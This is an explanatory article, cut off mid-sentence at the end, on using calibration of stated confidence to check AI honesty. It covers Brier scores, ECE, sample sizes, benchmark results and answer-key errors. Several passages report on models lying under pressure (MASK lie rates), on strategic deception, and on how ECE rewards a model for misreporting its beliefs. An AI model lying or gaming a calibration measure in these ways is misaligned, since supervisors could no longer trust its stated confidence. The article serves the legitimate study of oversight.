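# Calibration as a statistical check on AI honesty

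## Calibration, truthfulness and honesty

Calibration is how closely the probabilities someone states match how often the predicted events or claims turn out to be true. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 90% of the days when she gives a 90% chance of rain. Researchers apply the same standard to language models. A model can state its confidence in an answer ("I am 90% sure"), and anyone who records many such answers can compare the stated confidence with the share that were right.

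The comparison matters for AI safety because people want to use models on questions they cannot settle themselves, and need to know whether a model's answers reflect the information it has. They can rarely tell from one answer. A long record of the model's stated probabilities can at least show that those probabilities are wrong, without access to the model's internals. How much this reveals about honesty depends on what honesty means for a machine, which researchers have defined in several ways.

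### Truthfulness and honesty

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes truthfulness, which means stating only what is true, from honesty, which means stating only what one believes. If a model's training data ended before an election and it names the defeated president as the current one, it is honest, since it reports what its information supports, but untruthful. If a model believes an approaching object is a plane but calls it a bird in order to mislead, it is dishonest, even if the object is a bird and the statement is therefore truthful. A system whose beliefs were all true would be truthful whenever it was honest.

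An evaluator can check truthfulness by comparing a statement with the world, but checking honesty requires comparing it with the model's belief, and there is no agreed way to identify that belief. Evans and colleagues take no firm position on how to ascribe beliefs to an AI system. They expect a good method to identify beliefs that predict what the system does when it acts competently and that correspond to the computations behind its behaviour. They recommend holding AI to truthfulness rather than honesty, partly because such a method may never work for every kind of system. They also see a loophole in honesty. If training rewards both honesty and some false statement, a system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood.

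A fuller definition of honesty is more useful for work on calibration. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, call a model honest if it can communicate in natural language everything it represents internally and does not misrepresent any internal state. A system that never says anything fails this definition, although it trivially meets the earlier one, as Evans and colleagues point out. The newer definition also requires what a model says to match how strongly it believes it. If a model states an answer without qualification when its information makes that answer only 60% likely, it misrepresents its internal state, even though it leans towards that answer.

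Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) offer a rival definition of honesty that mostly leaves out degrees of certainty. Their definition in *Alignment for Honesty*, based on the Analects of Confucius, is that an honest model answers the questions it knows and admits ignorance of the rest. Since they cannot see what a model knows, they approximate it by accuracy. They sample several answers to the same question and, in their simplest method, treat the answer as known if the share of correct ones reaches a threshold. This is workable for training, but it does not separate honesty from competence. A model that knew an answer and reliably gave a false one would count as not knowing it.

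The distinction matters in practice because accuracy and honesty can move in opposite directions. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured the two separately with a test of about 1,500 examples. They first give a model a reason to say something false about a fact, for example by asking it to draft a press statement. They then ask about the same fact three times in a neutral way, adding two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no, and take a consistent reply as the model's belief. If the model's statement under pressure contradicts that belief, they count it as a lie. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Among the leading models they reported, the share of examples on which a model lied ranged from about 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. These rates are dated, since the models are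 from 2025 and earlier, but accuracy cannot stand in for honesty because a model that knows more does not necessarily say what it knows. The method would also count a model as honest if it gave the same false answer with and without pressure.

### Stated confidence and belief

A model's stated confidence is the probability it reports for its own answer or claim. Lin and colleagues call this "verbalized probability" and distinguish it from the probabilities a language model computes internally when it chooses its next word. Those internal probabilities apply to specific wordings, so if a claim can be worded in many ways, each wording may have a low probability even when the model has excellent grounds for the claim. Stated confidence applies to the claim itself, and it is available from any model that produces text, even if outsiders cannot obtain the model's internal probabilities.

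A model's belief is the probability that its own information supports, whether or not it reports that probability. The idea comes from forecasting theory. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid described a forecaster's probability as a degree of belief given the information available at the time. This belief does not have to match a "true" probability of rain tomorrow, and Dawid doubted that such a quantity is meaningful for a single day. In his view, one advantage of calibration is that it can be checked without a true probability, using only the forecasts and a record of what happened.

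With these terms, calibration has an exact definition. Write q for stated confidence. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value of q,

Pr(answer is correct | stated confidence = q) = q.

Of the answers a calibrated model gives with 70% confidence, 70% are correct, and the same holds at 20% or 95%. Calibration is defined by stated confidence and outcomes, not by what the model believes.

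### One answer and two hundred

It is hard to show that a model lied about a single belief. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers cannot yet say how well a lie detector for AI works, because they lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. To label an example, researchers must judge what the model believed and what it was trying to do. A model that developers have tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice may do so by reflex, without trying to make Alice believe anything. A model in a fictional scenario may be playing a part, and Smith and colleagues take one example of this ambiguity from MASK. A prompt can also change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts an earlier one can still be honest. Ren and colleagues try to avoid this problem by excluding prompts that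 present new evidence, but a designer cannot be certain which prompts a model will treat as evidence.

Smith and colleagues focus on strategic deception, which is narrower than misreporting a belief. A stated probability is even harder to fault on the basis of one answer. If a model assigns 70% confidence to an answer and the answer is wrong, the model may have done nothing improper, since three in ten answers given at that confidence should be wrong.

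A model's stated confidence can be tested over many answers. Suppose a model gives 200 answers with 70% confidence and 110 of them are right. If each answer had a 70% chance of being right, and the answers were independent, the expected number right would be 140, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 6.5. The actual count is more than four and a half standard deviations below that, and the chance of 110 or fewer is about 5 in a million. We can therefore reject the 70% figure without knowing what the model believed about any of the 200 questions.

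Dawid discusses the same reasoning for a forecaster who gives medians for a long list of unrelated quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury. The forecaster then learns that 80% of the true values lie above his medians. This result was almost impossible under his own probabilities, so it is natural to reject the basis for them, as in a significance test.

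The calculation assumes that the answers are independent, which is a real weakness when testing language models. If the 200 questions came in 20 batches of ten, and one misunderstanding made a whole batch right or wrong together, a result of 110 or fewer would have a probability of about 11%, too high to refute the model's stated confidence. Dawid shows that a forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast can't explain a poor result this way, because his own probabilities imply that the events he keeps putting at 70% behave like independent trials. A model under test usually gets no feedback between questions, so whoever runs the test has to choose questions whose errors are unlikely to share a cause.

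A failed calibration check also doesn't show why the model failed. The model may have reported 70% when it had grounds for only 55%, which is dishonest. Or its information may have supported 70% but been misleading, in which case the model honestly reported a poor belief.

### Resolution

A model can be calibrated and still tell its user very little. Dawid describes a forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day. This forecaster is well calibrated but never distinguishes wet days from dry ones. He lacks resolution, the extent to which stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If the model with 110 right answers out of 200 had stated 55% confidence every time, it would have had perfect calibration and no resolution.

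In weather forecasting, where calibration is often called reliability, Zhu and Ebert describe the two as independent attributes, and say that statistical correction can always repair calibration but cannot improve the other. In the example, a user who knows the model's record can read every "70%" as "55%", and the corrected numbers will fit the past answers exactly, but she still cannot tell which 110 answers were correct.

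### The Brier score

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau introduced a single score that reflects both attributes in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He was responding to a complaint that scoring systems encouraged forecasters to hedge or "play the system" by announcing whatever would score well instead of what they thought would happen. He wanted a score that gave them no reason to do this. For an answer that is either right or wrong, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower scores are better. A wrong answer scores 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.36 at 60%.

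Let p be the model's belief that its answer is right and q the confidence it states. By its own information, the model expects a loss of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on q, so the expected loss is smallest when q equals p. If a model's belief is 70%, its expected loss is 0.21 for a stated probability of 70%, 0.25 for 90% and 0.30 for 100%.

Scoring rules with this property are called proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a rule as proper if no report has a better expected score than one's true belief, and as strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. The Brier score is strictly proper. A rule that penalizes the absolute difference between stated confidence and outcome, instead of the squared difference, is not, because it rewards exaggeration. Under that rule, a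 model with a belief of 70% has an expected penalty of 0.42 if it states 70% but only 0.30 if it states 100%.

Brier's example used ten rain forecasts, and it rained on three of those occasions. His formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores are twice those given here. The actual forecasts scored 0.095. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.21, and forecasting 20% every time would have scored 0.22. The identity above, with the observed frequency of 0.3 in place of p, explains the 0.01 difference between these two scores, which is the square of the 0.1 gap between 20% and the observed frequency.

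The Brier score also splits into parts that measure calibration and resolution. The calibration term is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right at that confidence. The resolution term is the average squared gap between those shares and the overall share of right answers, b. The Brier score equals the calibration term, minus the resolution term, plus b(1 − b), which measures how mixed the outcomes were. The table applies this to three models that each get 110 of 200 answers right, so b(1 − b) is 0.2475.

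| Confidence the model states | Calibration term | Resolution term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on all 200 answers | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.2700 |
| 55% on all 200 answers | 0 | 0 | 0.2475 |
| 90% on 100 answers (90 right), 20% on the other 100 (20 right) | 0 | 0.1225 | 0.1250 |

Most of the improvement comes from resolution, which is also harder than calibration to achieve without knowing anything. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, recall a 1998 theorem by Foster and Vohra that some procedures produce forecasts that end up calibrated no matter what the outcomes turn out to be. A forecaster can follow such a procedure using only past outcomes, so good calibration alone is poor evidence of expertise.

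Calibration is valuable to someone who has to act on forecasts. Foster and Hart show that if she always takes the action that would be best if the forecast were right, her losses are in effect a proper scoring rule. The calibration part of that score is exactly her regret, the extra loss from acting on the stated probabilities instead of on how often the events happened when those probabilities were given.

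### The weak supervisor

All of this requires someone who can find out which answers were right. A weak supervisor is a person or model that oversees a more capable model and can check only some of its answers. Evans and colleagues describe the dilemma that arises when the stronger model makes a claim the supervisor cannot verify. If the supervisor penalises the claim, users lose the benefit of the model's better understanding, but if it accepts the claim, the model is free to lie. In 2021 they wrote that this was not yet a problem, because a group of human experts could outdo AI on almost any question. They expected experts to lose this advantage one topic at a time.

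A record of stated confidence gives the supervisor a partial way around the dilemma, because it can score answers later without knowing them when it asks. A question is checkable if the supervisor can establish the answer in time to score it, either now, as with a sum it can redo, or later, as with next year's weather on a given day. Otherwise the question is unresolvable. Evans and colleagues mention two questions on which careful people reach contradictory conclusions without obvious error, namely how common life is in the observable universe and how minimum wage laws affect employment. Whether a question is checkable depends on the supervisor and the deadline. An open problem in mathematics becomes checkable once someone publishes a proof that the supervisor can follow, but the supervisor cannot score a forecast for 2050 in time to decide whether to deploy a model this year.

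Unresolvable questions have no outcome to put into the Brier score. These are often the questions on which a supervisor most needs the stronger model's help, yet the supervisor has only the model's record on other questions to go on. It therefore matters whether calibration trained on questions the supervisor can check holds on questions it cannot. Evans and colleagues raised the parallel question about truthfulness and called the answer "very unclear". The other difficulty would remain even if every question were checkable, because calibration compares stated confidence with outcomes, while honesty compares it with belief. Lin and colleagues concede that calibration is compatible with a certain kind of dishonesty, which raises the question of whether a model can be well calibrated while misreporting what it believes.

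## How to measure calibration from checked answers

To measure calibration, a supervisor needs a set of questions with an answer key, the model's answers, and its stated confidence in each answer. The arithmetic takes a few lines, but it is harder to collect the answers properly and to know how far to trust the result.

### Collecting the answers

The supervisor should start by sampling the kind of questions she wants to learn about herself, because a model that picks its own questions may leave out the ones it would judge badly. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and gave each a probability of success between 50% and 99%. This test measures how well the model judges problems that already look promising to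 it, which may differ from how well it judges problems that someone else brings. Eight of the probabilities were also not really forecasts, because published results had already settled six of the conjectures and the model solved the other two while compiling the list.

Next, the supervisor records each answer and its stated confidence before she checks anything. She can ask for both at once. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with multiple-choice questions. The model is told to give a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100, with 25 meaning a random guess among four options. She can also ask for the confidence before the model starts work. *Blind Spots* (2026), a study of tasks carried out at a computer terminal, shows a model only the instructions for a task and collects five estimates of its chance of success. It then compares their mean with how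 often the model succeeds over repeated attempts.

A model's measured calibration depends on when it is asked for its confidence and how the request is worded. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) put the same trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. DeepSeek Flash was much better calibrated when it stated its confidence along with its answer than when it was asked afterward, in a second request, how likely that answer was to be right. Rewording the second request in two ways that kept its meaning changed confidence by 4 to 8 percentage points on average and moved between 4% and 9% of answers across an 80% threshold. A supervisor should therefore choose one wording in advance, since trying several and keeping the most flattering can make a model look better calibrated.

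She also needs a rule for refusals. If she drops them, a model can improve its record by declining the hardest questions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues replace each refusal with a randomly chosen answer at 25% confidence. This closes the loophole, but a random choice among four options is right a quarter of the time, so refusals count as perfectly calibrated guesses. Almost a fifth of the answers recorded for GPT-5 Nano, the model that refused most, were these random guesses.

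### A worked example

Suppose a supervisor has checked 1,000 answers from a model that stated only three levels of confidence. The error bars in the table show the usual 95% margin for a share estimated from that many answers.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 400 | 340 | 85% ± 3.5 | −5 points | 3.3 |
| 70% | 300 | 195 | 65% ± 5.4 | −5 points | 1.9 |
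| 50% | 300 | 165 | 55% ± 5.6 | +5 points | 1.7 |

Researchers often plot a table like this as a reliability diagram, with stated confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. This model is therefore overconfident at 90% and 70% and underconfident at 50%.

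The most common summary of the diagram is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It is the average size of the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each group, or bin:

ECE = 0.4 × |0.90 − 0.85| + 0.3 × |0.70 − 0.65| + 0.3 × |0.50 − 0.55| = 0.05.

ECE measures the size of the gaps but not their direction. The model's average stated confidence is 72% and it is right 70% of the time, so it is overconfident by 2 points on average. This is smaller than the ECE because gaps in opposite directions partly cancel.

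The Brier score uses the same record. At 90% confidence, each right answer adds 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81, for a total of 52 across the 400 answers. The answers at 70% add 69, and those at 50% add 75. The sum is 196, or 0.196 per answer.

This splits into the parts introduced earlier. Every gap is 0.05, so the calibration term is 0.05², or 0.0025. The overall share of right answers is 70%, which gives an outcome variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and a resolution term of

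0.4 × (0.85 − 0.70)² + 0.3 × (0.65 − 0.70)² + 0.3 × (0.55 − 0.70)² = 0.0165.

The Brier score is then 0.0025 − 0.0165 + 0.21 = 0.196. Correcting the miscalibration completely would improve the score only to 0.1935.

If the model had instead stated 70% for every answer, its ECE would have been zero, but its Brier score would have been worse, at 0.21, because the stated confidence would have had no resolution. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that ECE misses this difference. Many studies therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.66 for the model in the table and 0.50 for a model that always states 70%. It depends only on the order of the confidence levels, so it doesn't measure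 calibration.

### Sampling error

All three gaps in the table are 5 points, but only the gap at 90% is clear evidence of miscalibration. If the 90% is accurate, the supervisor should expect 360 right answers out of 400, with a standard deviation of 6, by the same calculation used earlier for 200 answers. The actual count of 340 is 3.3 standard deviations lower, and the chance of 340 or fewer is about 1 in 1,000. At 70% she should expect 210 right answers with a standard deviation of 7.9, and at 50% she should expect 150 with a standard deviation of 8.7. Both actual counts differ from these by 15. A perfectly calibrated model would show a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 7% of the time at 70% and 9% of the time at 50%.

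The same calculation gives the number of answers a test needs. A 5-point gap equals two standard deviations with 144 answers at 90% confidence, 336 at 70% and 400 at 50%. Each confidence level needs its own set of answers, so a test covering the whole range needs a few thousand to detect gaps of this size reliably.

They also assume that the answers are independent. If several answers can fail for the same reason, a common remedy is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the original one and recalculates the score. *Blind Spots* redraws its tasks 1,000 times with replacement and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. It redraws whole tasks, including every attempt at each, so ten attempts at one task are not counted as ten separate pieces of evidence. A supervisor who suspects that questions on one topic share errors could redraw topics in the same way.

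Sampling error also tends to raise ECE. ECE adds up the absolute sizes of the gaps, so chance gaps above and below the diagonal do not cancel, and even a perfectly calibrated model has a positive expected ECE on any finite test. For a model that states the three levels in the table, in the same proportions, the expected value is about 0.018 over 1,000 answers and 0.056 over 100. An ECE of 0.05 is a sign of miscalibration over 1,000 answers, but over 100 it is slightly below the expected value for a perfectly calibrated model.

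### The choice of bins

Real models usually state many confidence levels, so the supervisor has to group them. Suppose she puts the 70% and 50% answers from the table into one bin. Their average stated confidence is 60%, and 360 of the 600 are right, which is also 60%. The two gaps cancel, and ECE falls from 0.05 to 0.02.

Very narrow bins have the opposite effect. If the model had stated a slightly different number each time, such as 90.01% and then 90.02%, and every number had its own bin, accuracy in each bin would be 0% or 100%. ECE would then be about 0.37 for practically the same answers.

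The differences are smaller with real models, but they can change a comparison. ffrench-Constant and colleagues calculated calibration error with ten equal-width bins and again with a method that smooths the reliability diagram instead of binning it. Claude Opus 4.6 had an error of 0.069 with bins and 0.059 with smoothing, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 0.086 with bins and 0.115 with smoothing. The gap between the two models was therefore more than three times as large with smoothing, at 0.056 instead of 0.017.

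Using bins of equal width also leaves some nearly empty when a model states high confidence most of the time. Meyer and colleagues avoid this by putting equal numbers of answers into each bin. The number of bins should grow with the sample, but slowly enough that the number of answers per bin also grows. For example, it can be the cube root of the number of answers, which gives ten bins for 1,000 answers and four or five for 100. The supervisor should choose a rule before she sees the results.

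### How ECE can reward misreporting

So far the supervisor has only wanted to describe a model. If she also rewards models for low ECE, or selects the model with the lowest, she can encourage them to report something other than their beliefs. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) illustrates this with a model whose beliefs are spread evenly between one third and two thirds and are accurate, so that answers it believes with probability 0.4, for example, are right 40% of the time.

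If the model states 50% for every answer, all the answers share one bin. About half will be right, so ECE will reflect only sampling error, which averages about 0.013 over 1,000 answers. If the model reports its beliefs exactly, almost every stated number is different. With a separate bin for each number, every gap is at least one third, because the outcome is 0 or 1 and the stated confidence lies between one third and two thirds, and the expected ECE is about 0.48. The honest reports score far worse even though they are perfectly calibrated in the long run and contain more information.

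Wider bins reduce the problem but don't remove it. With ten bins of equal width and 1,000 answers, the honest model's expected ECE is about 0.025, still nearly twice that of a model that always states 50%. The honest model's beliefs fall into four bins, each with its own sampling error, while the constant model's answers all fall into one. Even a slightly miscalibrated model that always states 51% would have a lower expected ECE than the honest one.

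Hartline and colleagues show that ECE and the other calibration measures in use before their work share this weakness. With any of these measures, replacing all of a model's reports with their average never increases the error, whatever the outcomes. In the worked example, the average stated confidence is 72%. If the model had stated 72% every time, its ECE would have fallen from 0.05 to 0.02, while its Brier score would have risen from 0.196 to about 0.210.

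### A truthful calibration measure

Hartline and colleagues call a calibration measure truthful if a model can never lower its expected error by reporting anything other than its beliefs. They propose one such measure, the averaged two-bin calibration error. To calculate it, the supervisor takes these steps:

1. Choose a threshold t between 0 and 1, and divide the answers into those with stated confidence below t and those with stated confidence of t or more.
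2. In each group, add up the stated confidences, subtract the number of right answers, and square the result.
3. Add the two squares and divide by N², where N is the number of answers.
4. Average the result over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

In the worked example, the stated confidences add up to 20 more than the number of right answers at the 90% level, 15 more at the 70% level, and 15 fewer at the 50% level. A threshold between 0.5 and 0.7 separates the 50% answers from the others, which gives (−15)² + 35² = 1,450. A threshold between 0.7 and 0.9 gives 0² + 20² = 400, and any other threshold leaves all the answers in one group, which also gives 400. Thresholds between 0.5 and 0.7 make up a fifth of the range, so the average is 0.2 × 1,450 + 0.8 × 400 = 610. Dividing by 1,000² gives 0.00061. A perfectly calibrated model that stated the same confidences would average about 0.00017.

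The proof that this measure is truthful uses a basic fact about independent events, that the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. Let pᵢ be the model's belief about answer i and qᵢ its stated confidence. By the model's own information, the expected squared difference for any group of answers is

(Σqᵢ − Σpᵢ)² + Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The first part is never negative, and it is zero if the model reports its beliefs. The second part is the unavoidable noise in the outcomes. The total noise across all groups is the same however the answers are divided, so a model gains nothing by steering its answers into fewer groups. Reporting its beliefs therefore gives the model the lowest possible expected error.

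Ordinary ECE, even with squared gaps, divides each bin's result by the number of answers in it. Small and large bins therefore contribute about the same expected noise, and the total grows with the number of bins in use. This is why a model can get a better score by stating the same confidence for every answer. If all bins hold the same number of answers, the division no longer matters. Hartline and colleagues show that squared ECE with equal-sized bins is truthful too, if ties are broken at random.

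Estimating the two-bin error to within ε takes a number of answers proportional to 1/ε². Hartline and colleagues also work out how small a miscalibration the two-bin error can detect. They state the result in terms of smooth calibration error, which is related to ECE but does not jump when stated confidence changes slightly. With N answers, the two-bin error can distinguish a calibrated model from one whose smooth calibration error is at least a constant divided by √N, and no other test can improve on this by more than a constant factor. A supervisor therefore needs four times as many answers to detect a miscalibration half as large.

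Honesty lowers the expected error only slightly, however. For the model with beliefs between one third and two thirds, the expected two-bin error over 1,000 answers is about 0.00024 if it reports its beliefs and 0.00025 if it always states 50%. A model that knew the exact average of its beliefs on the test could state that average for every answer and do as well as an honest one. The proof also assumes that outcomes are independent and that the model learns none of them until it has given all its answers.

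The Brier score needs neither condition, because it is proper for each answer separately. It also rewards resolution. But it can't replace a calibration measure, because it does not approach zero for a calibrated model that is often unsure. A supervisor who wants a model to report its beliefs should score its answers with the Brier rule or another proper rule, and use the reliability diagram and a calibration error to see where the reported probabilities are miscalibrated.

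### What developers publish

Few developers publish the numbers this check requires. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports for recent models from nine families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found dozens of capability and safety benchmarks but no calibration results, though they note that they may have missed isolated cases. The GPT-4 technical report included calibration results, but later releases did not.

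Developers do report related tests. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) gives results on AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on 41 topics that the model must answer without looking anything up. A correct answer earns 1 point, an incorrect one loses 1, and an abstention earns 0. Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57. If a model assigns probability p to its answer being correct, its expected score for answering is 2p − 1, so it should answer whenever p is above 50%. The score rewards a model for correctly estimating whether its answer is more likely right than wrong, but it does not distinguish an answer given at 55% confidence from one given at 99%.

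A supervisor also needs to know how many items a test had to put error bars on its results. Fortune (2026) quoted Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complaining that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra gives barely any details of the company's internal hallucination benchmark, not even the number of test items.

### Independent tests

Independent researchers have measured calibration more directly. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 private questions that the first author wrote without AI assistance. The questions cover spatial reasoning, precise calculation, exact words from well-known texts, and facts that a model could know only by having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model answered the full set three times. One human volunteer answered it once, with internet access and one minute per question.

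| Tested | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

Random guessing at 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stated either about 25% or more than 80% confidence for nearly every answer, with little relation to whether it was right. The study calls Claude Opus 4.6 the best-calibrated model because it has the lowest Brier score, but GPT-5 Standard has a slightly lower ECE, and there is too little data to tell which is better calibrated. The study reports how much results varied across three runs on the same 200 questions, but not how much they might vary with different questions.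 Newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, tested more recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. They asked 287 yes-or-no questions about events after 1 July 2026, such as whether British economic growth in the second quarter would exceed 0.6%. The outcomes were already known, but the models could search only material published before 1 July. The best models had Brier scores of roughly 0.17 to 0.18, compared with 0.25 for always stating 50%. On questions that also appeared on the prediction market Polymarket, the leading models were about as accurate as the market. Wang and colleagues also calculate ECE with ten bins, so each bin holds 29 forecasts on average. For a bin of 29 forecasts near 50%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 9 percentage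 points.

The test also included two models whose developers had trained them to return calibrated probabilities. They worked without search and scored close to what a constant forecast of 50% would score. Without search, even the strongest general model did only modestly better, so these models probably lacked information more than anything else.

A forecasting test can also be too small to support its conclusions. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four AI agents forecast the tournament's 104 matches. Their ECEs, for the outcome each agent considered most likely, were 0.068 for Gemini, 0.097 for Grok, 0.111 for ChatGPT and 0.116 for Claude. Gemini had the lowest ECE but the worst Brier score. The study concludes that calibration separates the agents. But with five equally filled bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have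 an expected ECE of nearly 0.09 over 104 matches, so chance could account for most of these values. All four agents were underconfident, but their results are not independent evidence of miscalibration, because they forecast the same matches in a tournament where favourites did unusually well.

The trivia test by Meyer and colleagues has a similar limitation. After they corrected the answer key, DeepSeek Flash had an ECE of 0.029 and Claude Sonnet 5 had 0.048, both very low. But the models made nine and eight errors on the 99 questions, and Meyer and colleagues say that so few errors allow only a descriptive result.

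*AI4Fire* (2026), a study of wildfire tasks, shows why it helps to publish the parts of the Brier score. In one setting, Claude Opus 5's stated probabilities of fire had a Brier score of 0.230, worse than the study's reference forecast by 0.048 (95% interval 0.016 to 0.079). In another, they scored 0.161 and beat the reference by 0.021 (0.004 to 0.039). The resolution term, which measures how well the model distinguished likely fires from unlikely ones, was similar in both settings, at 0.061 and 0.070. The calibration term fell from 0.069 to 0.009, so nearly all of the improvement came from better calibration.

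The largest calibration errors come from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, some with disputed official answers. Scale AI, which runs the leaderboard, asks models to state their confidence and reports a root-mean-square calibration error, the square root of the average squared gap, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. In February 2026 the error was 46% for Claude Opus 4.6, 49% for GPT-5 Pro and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The three models answered between 32% and 46% of the questions correctly.

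Claude Opus 4.6 was far worse calibrated on the exam than on the 200 multiple-choice questions in ConfidenceBench, where its ECE was only 0.069. The difference in formulas cannot explain this contrast. The gap between confidence and accuracy in a bin cannot exceed 1, so for the same bins an ECE of 0.069 means a root-mean-square error of at most √0.069, or about 26%.

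## What errors in the supervisor's answer key do to the score

Some of the calibration error on *Humanity's Last Exam* may come from errors in the exam's answer key. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for literature research, found that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions had wrong or misleading official answers, as The Decoder reported in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Scale AI's own check put the rate at 18%. If a model answers such a question correctly with 95% confidence, the supervisor may mark the answer wrong and count the model as overconfident.

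Even a small share of errors can change which model looks best. The Stanford AI Lab puts the error rate of GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, at up to 5%. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on it before researchers revised the flawed questions, and second afterwards. Automatic checkers make errors too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a test on mathematics problems in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model acting as judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

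The effect on a calibration check depends mainly on whether the model can predict the errors.

### Random errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is really correct, and not on anything else about the question or the answer. Suppose the supervisor makes such errors at rate e, on right and wrong answers alike, and the model believes with probability p that its answer is correct. She marks it correct either because it is correct and she makes no error, which has probability (1 − e)p, or because it is wrong and she makes one, which has probability e(1 − p). The total is

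m = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p.

If the supervisor mismarks 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones (e = 0.1), and the AI's honest confidence in an answer is 95% (p = 0.95), the probability that she marks it correct is m = 0.86. The Brier score compares the AI's stated confidence, q, with her mark instead of the truth, so the expected loss is (q − m)² + m(1 − m). Reporting 86% minimizes this loss, and an honest report of 95% raises it by 0.0081.

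Random errors in the answer key pull the report that scores best toward 50%. If 10% of the answers are wrong, that report stays between 10% and 90%, however sure the model is. An honest, perfectly calibrated model's reports therefore look too high above 50% and too low below it.

The two kinds of error often have different rates. Gupta and Joshi give the general formula m = a + (1 − a − b)p, where a is the share of wrong answers the checker accepts and b is the share of correct answers it rejects. If the errors of the language-model judge above were random, a model scored by it would do best to report 81% when its belief is 95%, and 44% when its belief is 20%.

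Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, show a similar effect in training. They replaced some training labels with random wrong ones, trained a small classifier on tasks such as choosing the department to handle a support ticket, and tested it on unaltered labels. With no labels replaced, its mean confidence was 6.6 points above its accuracy. With 10%, 20% and 40% replaced, it was 4.6, 12.3 and 24.3 points below. With 40% replaced, the classifier was right about 78% of the time, but its mean confidence was about 54%. This is roughly what the formula predicts, since no answer can have more than a 60% chance of matching a label if 40% of labels are wrong. The study covers one small model, with a single run at each noise level.

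### Correcting for a known error rate

A supervisor who knows e can reverse the formula. If she marks a share s of some group of answers correct, her estimate of the share that is really correct is

(s − e)/(1 − 2e).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. In the earlier example, the supervisor marked 85% of the answers given at 90% confidence as right. If 5% of her marks were random errors, the corrected estimate is 88.9%, and most of the apparent overconfidence disappears. She doesn't have to find out which marks are wrong, because the correction needs only the average error rate in each bin (*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, 2026).

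This corrects her measurement, but a model that she rewards with the ordinary Brier score still does best to report 86% when it believes 95%. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, work that Wang later joined, correct the reward itself. Write R for the Brier score the report would earn if the answer were right, (1 − q)², and W for the score if it were wrong, q². The supervisor then gives these scores:

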